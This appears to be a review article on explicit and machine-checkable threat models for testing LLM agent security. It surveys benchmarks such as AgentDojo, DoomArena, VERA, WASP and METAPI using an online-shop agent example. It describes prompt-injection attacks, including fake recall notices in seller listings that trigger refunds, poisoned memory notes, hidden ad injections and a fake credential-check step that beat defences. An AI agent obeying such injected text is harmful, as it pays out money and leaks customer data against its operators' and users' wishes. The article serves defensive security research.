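# Explicit and machine-checkable threat models in AI agent security testing

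## Threat models and agent security tests: the basic ideas

A threat model states who the attacker is, what it can access, what it knows, what resources it may use and what its goal is. A test result for an AI agent applies only under the threat model used in the test. For example, testers who let the attacker edit one product description learn very little about an attacker who can rewrite the agent's instructions. A threat model is explicit when the testers have written it down, and machine-checkable when a program can compare it with the record of a test and detect whether the attack violated it.

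### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Suppose an online shop runs one as its support agent, and customers type questions to it. The shop's standing instructions to the agent, known as a system prompt, include the refund rules. Its four tools let it search the catalogue, look up an order, issue a refund, and save a note to a long-term memory that it consults in later conversations. Outside sellers write the product descriptions in the catalogue, and nobody at the shop reads them before they go live.

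Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop of such an agent as two formulas. At step t the model f picks an action a:

aₜ ∼ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory (every earlier action, together with whatever came back), and Mₜ is the memory, in which Siu and colleagues include the system prompt. The action then changes the environment E and produces an observation:

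(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The shop's environment consists of the catalogue, orders and payment records. A customer asks whether her kettle can go in the dishwasher. The agent searches the catalogue (a₁), receives the seller's description (obs₁) and writes an answer (a₂). The sign ∼ means that the model samples its action, so the same conversation can end in a refund on one run but not on the next.

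The security problem starts with obs₁, which adds whatever the seller wrote to the trajectory. The model's next action then depends on the seller's text as well as on the customer's question. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the order of precedence that agents are supposed to follow: developer, then operator (here the shop), then user, then environment. According to Chu, most agents implicitly give text from the environment a high level of trust, although they should trust it least. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion".

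### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means putting instructions in an agent's input so that the agent follows them against the wishes of someone with more authority. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells the agent to forget the refund rules and pay out twice. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. For example, a kettle seller might add a line to its own listing saying that a rival's kettle is under recall and that support agents should refund every order for it. The next customer who asks the agent to compare the two kettles would then get a refund she didn't request, and the rival would lose a sale. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022)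 and Greshake and colleagues (2023).

Siu and colleagues define indirect injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. They include the second condition because some outside instructions are ones the user wants followed, such as a recipe page that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. By this definition, a listing that reads "descale before first use" is harmless when the agent passes the advice on, and the false recall notice is an attack. They define direct injection as a conflict between an authenticated user's request and the objective that the system's instructions set. This also depends on context, since an internal auditor might properly ask for pricing details that a customer may not have.

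Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in indirect injection on 13 models. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. No model withstood every attempt, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the organisers have kept repeating the competition. The latest round listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is dated August 2026.

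The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see and control. In this competition the attacker controlled one fixed piece of one outside document, saw the whole conversation up to that point before writing anything, and knew the exact tool call to provoke. To have the same advantages, our kettle seller would need to know the customer's question and her order number in advance. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this is more generous than real life and call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right as far as the attacker's knowledge is concerned, but it is less clearly right for the percentages, because they average over participants of very different skill and a good attacker would presumably beat the average.

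### Two meanings of "threat model"

Dziemian and colleagues describe their attacker under the heading "Threat Model". Many software engineers would expect something else under that heading. According to Shostack (2007), in *the trouble with threat modeling*, some communities that ask for a threat model mean "which attackers are you trying to stop?", whereas at Microsoft, where Shostack helped product teams analyse their designs, the term meant "which attacks are you trying to stop?"

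In the Microsoft usage, threat modelling is a process whose output is a list of threats. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, reduces the process to four questions: what is the team building, what can go wrong, what should the team do about it, and was the work good enough? Engineers at the shop would draw the sellers, the catalogue, the agent and the payment system, perhaps go through a checklist such as STRIDE (six categories of threat), and then list the threats they found: seller text reaches a model that can move money, and a note saved in one customer's conversation can turn up in another's.

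Security analysis in cryptography and networking starts from stated assumptions about the attacker. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises writers of Internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have, including its information, computing power and control of the system. A threat model identifies the threats of concern and explicitly puts others out of scope. The usual Internet threat model assumes that the computers at both ends of a connection are sound and that the attacker has almost complete control of everything between them, so it can read, delete, alter and forge packets. A compromised computer at one end is out of scope because protection in that case is extraordinarily difficult.

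The two activities have different standards of success. The Manifesto lists the search for one perfect representation of a system among its "anti-patterns" and recommends making several. A team can also revise its list of threats for as long as the product exists. A test needs one attacker, and the testers have to define it before the first run. Otherwise, they can quietly strengthen or weaken it until the result looks right. The design process is still useful, because it is how the shop would discover that sellers are attackers worth testing against.

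Writers on language models often combine these meanings of "threat model". *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) defines a threat model as the risks for which someone evaluates a model, plus the actions and information available to the adversary. This definition joins a list of things that can go wrong with a set of assumptions about the adversary. The paper uses the assumptions to organise attacks, ranking them by the access each one needs, from typing into an application up to tampering with training data.

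### Where the fixed attacker comes from

Dolev and Yao (1983) observed in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* that informal arguments for a protocol's security are prone to error, and they gave examples. In one, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his public key, with her name unencrypted beside it. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret with the named sender's public key and sending it back. A saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it to Bob. Bob then encrypts the secret with the saboteur's public key, so the saboteur can read it without breaking the encryption.

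Alice and Bob can repair the protocol by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part, and Dolev and Yao prove that the repaired version is secure. Dolev and Yao also show that adding another layer of encryption to this version makes it breakable, even though the extra layer looks like a precaution.

Their proof has a definite meaning because the paper lists the saboteur's powers. He can obtain any message that crosses the network. He is a legitimate user, so he can start a conversation with anyone, and anyone may start one with him. He cannot break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public keys. Because the protocol and these powers are both written in formal notation, Dolev and Yao can give efficient algorithms that decide whether any attack exists on a protocol from either of two families. They also redo the analysis for a weaker saboteur who does not wait for other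 people to start conversations. Security against each saboteur is a different claim, and a reader can see exactly how the two claims differ.

A network saboteur has only messages to work with. Someone who attacks a spam filter can also exploit what the filter has learned, and descriptions of the attacker had to grow accordingly. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, whose paper first appeared in a journal in 2014, complained that earlier researchers had simulated attacks by criteria peculiar to each application, so that a designer could not reuse their methods elsewhere. They proposed to describe every attacker under the same headings:

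- The goal combines the kind of violation (of integrity, availability or privacy) with how targeted it is. A spammer may want to maximise the share of all spam that gets through; another attacker may want one particular person's fingerprint data.
- Knowledge covers the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the attacker gets from the classifier's answers.
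- Capability covers whether the attacker can influence training or only later inputs, how many samples it controls, and which features it can change without ruining the attack. Spam still has to advertise something.

Given all this, and assuming the attacker acts rationally, the best attack strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem. An evaluator can also use the headings to strengthen the attacker gradually. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by increasing what the attacker knew and how far it could alter its samples, which showed the designer how the classifier performed at several levels of risk.

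Most of the scheme applies to the shop. The kettle seller's goal is a refund on a rival's order, its knowledge may or may not include the name of the refund tool, and its capability is writing in a text field. The optimisation step applies badly, because nobody can calculate the most persuasive paragraph for a kettle listing. Testers have to search for it, with people or software, and what they find depends on how long they search. A threat model for an agent therefore needs to state the attacker's budget. Biggio, Fumera and Roli's scheme includes effort in the goal, for example when an attacker on privacy tries to keep the number of queries low.

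### Four dimensions for attackers of agents

Chu's survey adapts this tradition to agents and describes an attacker along four dimensions: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The false recall notice is one example. Another attack on the shop follows the threat model in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), where the attacker is an ordinary user who cannot access the memory directly but can send as many queries as the rate limits allow. In several conversations, a customer tells the support agent that the shop no longer asks for faulty goods back. The agent saves this as a note, and weeks later it refunds other customers who have returned nothing.

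| Dimension | Possible values | Seller's false recall notice | Customer's planted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | External; semi-trusted principal; supply chain | External: puts content where the agent will read it | Semi-trusted principal: a real customer with ordinary access |
| Knowledge | Black-box; gray-box; white-box | Black-box: sees only how the agent answers | Black-box: sees only how the agent answers |
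| Goal | Confidentiality; integrity; availability | Integrity: a refund nobody requested | Integrity: wrong decisions for later customers |
| Persistence | One-shot; persistent | One-shot: reading and refund fall in one conversation | Persistent: the attack spans many conversations |

The labels separate the two attacks well enough, and they show clearly that a test which wipes the agent's memory after each conversation cannot detect the planted note. But they are coarse enough that two teams could agree on all four and still test against very different attackers. "External" covers both a seller who can write a whole description and a passer-by who can only leave a one-line review. The seller is also arguably "semi-trusted", because it has an account with the shop. Its notice stays in the catalogue until somebody removes it, which does not fit "one-shot" well. None of the four dimensions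 records how many times the attacker may try.

### Three levels of explicitness

More precise wording would remove some of these ambiguities. The description's form also matters, because it determines which questions people can use the description to answer.

A threat model stated in prose might read: *A seller can edit the description of its own products, and may try ten times.* A person can use this to judge whether the attacker is realistic and is the one the shop should worry about. A person still has to make that judgment when the threat model is written in a machine-readable format.

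A machine-readable threat model holds the same content in a form that a program can parse:

`attacker: seller, can_write: [own_listing.description], max_attempts: 10`

A program can now check whether two tests declare the same attacker, or pick out of five hundred tests the ones in which the attacker can write to memory. This works only if everyone uses the field names in the same way, and its results reflect only what the testers declared. If a tester also edits the customer's order record to get an attack working and doesn't declare it, the file will still parse, but its description of the attacker will be false.

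A machine-checkable threat model comes with a rule that a program can find violated in the record of the test:

`every attacker write in the log is to own_listing.description, and the log has at most 10 attempts`

A conformance check uses a program to test whether the attack that ran stayed within the declared threat model. The edit to the order record fails this check if the log includes it.

Real tests mix the levels. Dziemian and colleagues mark the attacker's one point of entry in each scenario with a placeholder, `{fill}`, and insert the participant's text there, so a program can find and enforce that part of the threat model. They describe the attacker's knowledge in prose, saying that the attacker can see which tools the agent has used so far but not their full definitions. A program could verify what the competition's website displayed, but hardly what a participant already knew about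 a common tool.

Mathematical notation does not by itself make a threat model checkable. Siu and colleagues define indirect injection using one function that identifies which inputs the model treated as instructions and another that decides whether an action serves the user's task. They present both functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate, with heuristics or with another model as judge. But the notation does expose mistakes, including one of their own. Their formula for a secure action requires that the action serve the user's task. It also requires, for each instruction behind the action, that either the instruction come from an authenticated source or the action serve the user's task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the condition on sources excludes nothing. Yet their example of a source violation is a recipe website that tells a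 shopping agent which payment card to use, an action they accept as serving the task. The formula therefore permits an action that they describe in prose as a violation. An elementary logic solver would find the redundant condition immediately, whereas a conflict like this can go unnoticed in prose for a long time.

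## Attacker access: which parts of the agent's world the attacker controls

Access is the part of a threat model that test frameworks most easily turn into code. Regardless of the attacker's knowledge or goals, its text has to enter the agent's input somewhere, and a program can determine where. Some frameworks mark fields in the stored data that an attack may fill. Others place software between the agent and its environment that alters the data passing through.

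### Marked injection points

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated settings for agents: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent reads and changes the data in each setting by calling tools. Some data fields, such as the body of an email, contain placeholders. An attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. The agent sees that text only if it calls a tool that returns the field.

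AgentDojo largely removes this uncertainty. Each user task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it, and the helper function `get_injection_candidates` finds the placeholders that those calls will return. In an AgentDojo version of the shop, if a customer asked about a kettle, the attacker could use the placeholder in the kettle's listing but not one in the payment records, because the answer requires a catalogue search. A real seller has no guarantee that the agent will read its listing, since it cannot choose what customers ask. The ASR therefore measures how often an attack works when the user's task leads the agent to it, not how often that happens in a real shop.

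The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 40 × 6 = 240 security cases for the workspace, 21 × 5 = 105 for Slack, 20 × 7 = 140 for travel and 16 × 9 = 144 for banking, for a total of 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the newer total above 900. These totals overstate the variety of access. The helper function uses only the user task, so the attacker can write to the same fields in all nine cases for a given banking task.

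A placeholder also doesn't specify how much of the text the agent reads comes from the attacker. In the 2024 tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but in only 48% of cases overall. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the attacker's large share of the tool output in the Slack setting may explain this. Injections near the end of a tool result worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. A real attacker can sometimes control the position, for instance by choosing a name that sorts last in an alphabetical list, but AgentDojo did not allow this. It did allow the attacker to use every available placeholder, and the paper's sample attack writes the same text into all of them without checking whether one person could have done so.

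### DoomArena's configuration and gateway

Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, took the second approach, because they wanted to attack agents inside test environments that other people had already built. Their two main cases are τ-bench, where an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop, and BrowserGym, where an agent operates a web browser. The tester describes the attacker in an `AttackConfig` with three fields:

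- The attackable component is the part of the loop that the attacker controls, such as the user or the product catalogue.
- The attack choice is the program that produces the malicious content. It may return fixed strings one after another, or it may be a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes something new.
- The success filter is the success test, for example a check on whether the agent issued a refund.

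In this notation the kettle seller might be:

`AttackConfig(attackable_component={"type": "catalog"}, attack_choice=FalseRecallNotice(), success_filter=RivalOrderRefunded())`

A second program, the attack gateway, applies the configuration. Environments of this kind have a `reset()` function, which restores the starting state, and a `step()` function, which executes an action and returns the next observation. The gateway wraps the environment and replaces both functions with its own versions. When the support agent searches the catalogue, the gateway's `step()` gets the next text from the attack program and inserts it into the catalogue before returning the search result. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the agent receives an altered obsₜ and adds it to its trajectory like any other. If the configuration makes the user malicious instead, the gateway sends the attack's text to the agent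 as the customer's message. The agent's code stays the same in both cases.

The gateway's code determines what a component's name means. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the attacker controls the product catalogue that the agent consults, whereas the kettle seller can edit only its own listing. The name `catalog` would fit either kind of access. Two teams could therefore use identical configurations with different gateways and give their attackers quite different access.

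### Why two models changed places

In DoomArena, switching attackers requires changing only a few words. Boisvert and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 2.7% with a malicious user and 39.1% with a malicious catalogue. The rates for GPT-4o were 29.3% and 34.8%, so Claude did far better against the malicious user but slightly worse against the malicious catalogue. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that which model is more resistant can depend on what the attacker controls.

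The obvious reading is that Claude resisted malicious people well and malicious data badly. A caption in the paper encourages this reading by placing both settings in τ-bench's airline environment. The detailed results, however, put the catalogue attack in the retail environment, and the two settings differ in much more than access:

| | Malicious user | Malicious catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline tasks | 115 retail tasks |
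| Agent strategy | Tool calling | ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions |
| Attack | Social engineering | Information stealing |
| Attacker's goal | Unauthorised compensation or upgrades | The user's personal details, such as name and ZIP code |
| ASR, GPT-4o | 29.3% | 34.8% |
| ASR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 39.1% |

Any of these differences could affect the ASR. For example, an agent may be less likely to break a compensation policy than to pass on a name it already has, regardless of who asks. These numbers don't show how much of the increase from 2.7% to 39.1% comes from attacker access.

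Results from the same paper suggest that changing the tasks can be enough to change which model is more vulnerable. In BrowserGym, Boisvert and colleagues gave the attacker a banner advertisement with instructions hidden in its text description, which a browsing agent reads but a human visitor doesn't see. On 114 tasks in a copy of Reddit, the banner succeeded against GPT-4o in 80.7% of cases and against Claude in 60.5%. On 192 tasks in an online shop, the same kind of banner succeeded in 35.4% and 40.6% of cases, respectively. Both rates were clearly lower in the shop, but the order of the models there is uncertain because the gap between them is about as large as its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). The success of a pop-up advertisement also depended on the site, with an ASR against Claude of 88.5% on Reddit and 42.7% in the shop.

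The τ-bench reversal is also only partly supported. There is good evidence that Claude resisted malicious users better, because the 26.6-point gap is much too large to be chance. The evidence that it did worse with a malicious catalogue is thin. That gap is 4.3 points, on 115 tasks with three trials each. Even if all 345 runs per model were independent, which is a generous assumption because the tasks repeat, the gap's rough standard error would be 3.7 points.

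The browser results give a better comparison of access. On the same shopping tasks, Claude's ASR was 40.6% with the banner, 42.7% with the pop-up and 97.4% with both. If the two advertisements had worked independently, the combined rate would have been about 66% (1 − 0.594 × 0.573). Perhaps each made the other more believable. A tester who measured the two entry points separately would have badly underestimated an attacker who could buy both. Boisvert and colleagues also combined the malicious user with the malicious catalogue, and the ASR against GPT-4o rose to 70.8%. But they counted only runs where both attacks took place, so this rate has a different denominator from the others.

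### The same scenarios at three levels of access

To measure the effect of access, a tester has to vary it and hold the rest of the scenario fixed. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) come much closer to this with VERA, a framework described in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*. They run each of 1,600 base scenarios in three settings. Each scenario has an attacker's goal, a starting state and a program that tests for success. The first setting is benign and has no attacker. In the second, the attacker writes the user's messages and the tools return their true results. In the third, the attacker can also alter selected tool results.

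A gateway between the agent and its tools alters the tool results and records both the true result and the version the agent received. It has four modes: leave the result alone, add text after it, add text before it, or replace it entirely. A seller who can add a sentence to a listing corresponds to one of the modes that add text, while full replacement requires control of the whole data source. Feng and colleagues do not break their results down by mode, so the third setting mixes modest attackers with very powerful ones.

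They tested four agent frameworks, on several underlying models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3:

| Agent | ASR, user messages only | ASR, user messages and tool results | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% | −2.1 |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% | +4.7 |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% | +6.3 |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% | +4.4 |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% | +3.3 |

The last two settings use the same goals, starting states and agents, so the difference between them is easier to interpret than DoomArena's jump. It measures how much an attacker who already controls the user's messages gains by also altering tool results. The average gain was small, and for Claude Code it was slightly negative. Feng and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have recognised injected content in tool results and become more cautious. They give no margins of error, so the drop may also be noise.

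The paper concludes that the main vulnerability lies in the user's messages and that tool results are a secondary route. Its design cannot establish this, because the experiments never altered tool results alone. Even if altered tool results would have succeeded 90% of the time with an honest user, the measured increase could still be about three points, since control of the user's messages had already brought the average to 90.6% and left less than ten points to gain. The untested setting is also the one that matters most for indirect injection, where the customer is innocent and only the seller is hostile. VERA's gateway could presumably run it without new machinery.

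In the benign setting, the agents completed an average of 70.5% of legitimate tasks, under a demanding test of the final state. Feng and colleagues subtract this from the 90.6% attack success rate and treat the 20.1-point difference as the contribution of their adaptive attacker. But the difference doesn't measure any effect, because it compares completed legitimate tasks with successful attacks. A baseline for the attacker would need the same harmful outcomes and success tests, with a simpler attacker in place of the adaptive one.

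### Ordinary users and site owners

A test can control access perfectly and still give the attacker powers that no real attacker has. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work on web agents for this, because many of the attacks assumed control over an entire page. They point out that an attacker who controls the form fields on a web shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's credit card number and has no need to hijack an agent.

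Their own benchmark runs on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The attacker has the powers of an ordinary user. It can open issues, publish posts and comment, but it cannot change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The benchmark combines 21 attacker goals with two user tasks per site and two wordings of the injection, for 84 test cases. Even with only an ordinary user's powers, the attacker got agents from early 2025 to begin following its instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup. The agents achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17% of cases.

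The checkout argument is persuasive for sites that users have good reason to trust. It is weaker for agents that browse the open web, where some pages belong to attackers. An agent may also have access to things that an ordinary visitor would never enter into a form, such as the user's email inbox, so the owner of a malicious page would gain a lot by hijacking it. For some deployments, testers can therefore reasonably assume that the attacker controls a whole page, provided that they state this assumption and don't present the result as the risk from a hostile commenter.

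*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction in the first column of a table comparing six published attacks. A website owner can change anything on the page, down to individual pixels, while a malicious user can only post content, such as a seller's listing on a marketplace. The table attributes three of the attacks to a website owner and WASP to a malicious user. It also attributes VPI to a malicious user, but the paper's text attributes it to a website owner. The inconsistency may arise because VPI uses pop-ups as well as emails and messages. Anyone can send an email, but few people can put a pop-up on somebody else's site. Boisvert and colleagues instead describe an attacker who places pop-ups by buying advertising space. That is plausible only on a site that lets advertisers supply their own code, so the term "pop-up attack" does not specify what access the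 attacker needed.

*ceLLMate* (2025) avoids having to decide which text an attacker could plausibly post by assuming that the attacker already has full control of the agent. It describes a sandbox that limits what a browser agent can do, and it tests the sandbox with 12 scripts that directly carry out WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. The test therefore measures only the sandbox, not how easily the agent can be fooled.

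At the other extreme, *AdvSim2Real* (2026) relies on a model to judge which injections are plausible. It trains web agents in a simulated web, where a model trained on real browsing generates each page. The attacker plays a page author and may make one injection per run, after a clean first page. If the attacker requests a notice that an author could place, the simulator adds one in the style of the page. If the attacker requests something no author could do, such as removing the site, the simulator softens or ignores the request. Testers don't have to write out permissions for every website, but the limit on access depends on the simulator's judgment, and there is no fixed rule that another program could use to check it.

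Even when the attacker's permissions are simple, the test software can plant an attack in a way the attacker could not. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which builds on WASP, replaces content directly in the forum's database to plant its Reddit injections, and uses administrator powers to file its GitLab issues as an outside account. This is a sensible way to prepare hundreds of runs, but it gives the software far more power than the attacker it represents. A setup mistake could therefore give the attacker an edit that the website would have refused, and a conformance check is needed to detect it.

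### Text that the agent never reads

Attacker access depends on whether the agent reads what the attacker wrote, as well as on where the attacker can write. One of WASP's user tasks tells the agent to go to a GitLab issue and comment that "we are working on it". *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. An agent that skips the description will look secure even if it would have followed the injected instructions had it read them.

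The paper therefore replaces the task with one that requires the agent to read the description. The agent has to post one comment if the description mentions a critical loss of data and another if it doesn't. The paper also replaces WASP's default issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief", with titles that match the content. The attacker's permissions and 12 GitLab goals stay the same. If a threat model recorded only where the attacker may write, it would be identical for the old and new versions of the test.

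AgentDojo exposes the agent to attacker-controlled text by selecting fields that the task's tools will return. But a tool can return ten emails when the agent needs one, so the agent has to read some of the text carefully while the rest only passes through its context. These are different kinds of exposure, and an attacker who can choose between them might prefer either.

### Who owns the injected text

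*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into the threat model. Its toolkit converts ordinary tests of agent ability into security tests, starting from a run in which the agent completed its task without an attack. A language model works backwards through the run to identify the changes the task required, such as a payment, and the information the agent needed to make them, such as a bill. It divides everything the agent read into segments, each with one owner. A segment that supplied needed information is a "necessary read", and its owner is a participant in the task. Any other segment is an "accidental read", and its owner is a bystander.

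The attacker may edit only changeable text that it owns, and must plant the text before the run begins. What counts as an attack depends on the attacker's role. Wang and colleagues allow a bystander any malicious goal because it has no legitimate part in the task. A participant is supposed to influence the task, so they count only goals that exceed the participant's authority. A job applicant may claim expertise in AI security on a résumé, even falsely, but may not use the résumé to tell the agent to hire them. A company that changes the amount on its own bill is manipulating its own data, whereas an unrelated email that gets the agent to pay a different amount is an injection. In the shop, a seller whose kettle the customer asked about may describe the kettle however they like (other rules deal with false advertising), but may not order refunds for a rival's product.

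Wang and colleagues applied the toolkit to three existing benchmarks: AppWorld (personal assistants), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). The 150 tasks yielded 183 valid attacks, 94 in necessary reads and 89 in accidental reads. With DeepSeek's v4-flash model and no defence, the attack success rate was between 44% and 50% on each benchmark. In a comparison on AppWorld, the two positions had similar average success rates, and which had the higher rate varied by defence.

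This comparison is too weak to show that the position of an injection hardly matters. AppWorld supplied only 22 attacks in necessary reads and 29 in accidental ones, so a single attack moves a rate by three to five points. The goals also differed, since any goal counts as an attack when it comes from a bystander, but a participant's goal counts only if it exceeds the participant's authority. Wang and colleagues suggest that two effects may cancel out, because text in a necessary read is more relevant to the task but fewer goals are available there. A cleaner test would place the same goal in both positions, using only goals that count as attacks in either one, such as stealing the user's password.

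*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea of authority to cases very close to the shop. Its attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a buyer, seller, vendor or contributor to a software project, who can place content only in a source that this role normally controls. The attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, observe the agent's reasoning, intercept tool calls or alter anyone else's data. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false reason would be a lie but not an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

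Each request in Zhang and colleagues' test cases states which source settles the decision, so the agent doesn't have to guess. Programs then check who owns the source, whether the attacker's role can reach it and whether the injection is in the right place. People still have to judge whether the source has overstepped its authority. Two people reviewed the 111 draft cases, of which 90 survived. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker controlled the content and could have written it with the knowledge available to its role, 98.2% on whether accepting it would cause the harm, and 84.7% on whether it contradicted the source that the user had put in charge.

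## Attacker knowledge, adaptation and budget

A threat model has to state what the attacker knows, whether it learns from failed attempts, and how many attempts it may make, because attackers with the same access may differ in all three. For example, of two sellers who can edit the same listing, one might post the false recall notice once, while the other has read the shop's refund rules, sees what the agent does with each version of the notice, and rewrites it three hundred times.

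### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Under the definitions in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a black-box attacker can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker also has partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or tool descriptions. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output.

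Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents, of which 77 specify the attacker's access to the model and nine do not. In 51.9% of those 77 papers, the attacker can only query the model, and in 27.3% the attacker needs no access to it. The rest are white-box (15.6%) or grey-box (5.2%). Shahriar and colleagues take the success of black-box attacks as evidence that attackers can compromise agents without inside knowledge, but they acknowledge that these attacks are the easiest to study. Researchers also presumably seldom publish attacks that failed. The percentages therefore reflect what researchers chose to test and are weak evidence about how much an attacker needs to know.

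The labels "white-box" and "grey-box" suit a single model better than an agent. An attacker can know any one of the weights, the system prompt, the tool list, the defence and the user's task without knowing the others. If the shop runs its agent on an open-weight model, every seller can download the weights and is "white-box", even one who knows nothing about the refund tool. A former employee who remembers the system prompt and the tools is only "grey-box", but may well be more dangerous than that seller.

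Even the black-box label covers quite different attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides them by whether they see the model's scores for possible outputs or only the final text. They also differ in whether they can read the reasoning that many models write before they act. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference with a black-box attacker on 100 scenarios, with 150 queries each. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible. For the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 100% and 92%.

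Some papers avoid the problem by listing what the attacker knows. In Zhang and colleagues' refund disputes, the buyers and sellers know the public structure of the marketplace and can foresee which decisions their text may influence, but they don't know the user's exact request. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests detectors, programs that screen text for injections before a model reads it. Its attacker draws texts from a fixed collection of six types of injection. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that never sees the weights or the system prompt and isn't told which defences are in place. It knows the user's request, and after each attempt it reads the agent's tool calls, tool results and visible replies.

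| | Zhang and colleagues | Shire and Kim | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Agent | Detector | Agent |
| User's task | Knows only the kind of decision involved | Irrelevant: the detector sees one text at a time | Knows the exact request |
| Feedback | None: the text is in place before the run | None | Success or failure, plus the transcript |
| Attempts | One planted text per run | One per text | Up to 601 per scenario |

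Zhang and colleagues' attacker is the closest to a real seller. But they pair each attack with a task that raises the decision it targets, so the success rates, as in AgentDojo, apply only when the user's task suits the attack. Damianakis and Psounis call their attacker "deliberately permissive". They want to find out whether any injection still works against models that resist the standard ones, and they say that their numbers don't estimate the risk from real attackers.

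### Static tests and the attacker who moves second

Shire and Kim's attacker is static, meaning it gets no feedback and never changes its texts. A list of texts completely describes such an attacker. Shire and Kim publish checksums of their files, so a program can confirm that two laboratories used the same attacker. Adaptive attackers are much harder to reproduce. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most research groups release neither their code nor their attack models because they fear misuse.

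The disadvantage is that the defence's designers may have known all about the texts, whose writers knew nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own safety rules), using methods chosen and tuned for each defence. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Both findings have exceptions, which some later summaries leave out.

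Each of Nasr and colleagues' attacks repeatedly generates candidate texts, scores the responses and uses the best candidates to improve the next ones. The candidates can come from gradients, an attack model trained with reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier candidates, or people. More than 500 people took part through an online competition.

Two of the defences show why a fixed list of attacks was misleading. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on the request. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Sandwiching. One successful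 injection claimed that the agent had to complete a credential check before continuing with the user's request. Repeating the request does little to stop such an injection, because the injection presents the attacker's goal as a step towards what the user wants. A kettle seller could do the same by writing that agents must clear outstanding recall refunds before they compare products.

This result discredited static tests as evidence that a defence works, since a defence with a 1% attack success rate on old attacks can have a 95% rate on new ones. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to compare the 12 defences, because they tested different defences with different benchmarks and attacks.

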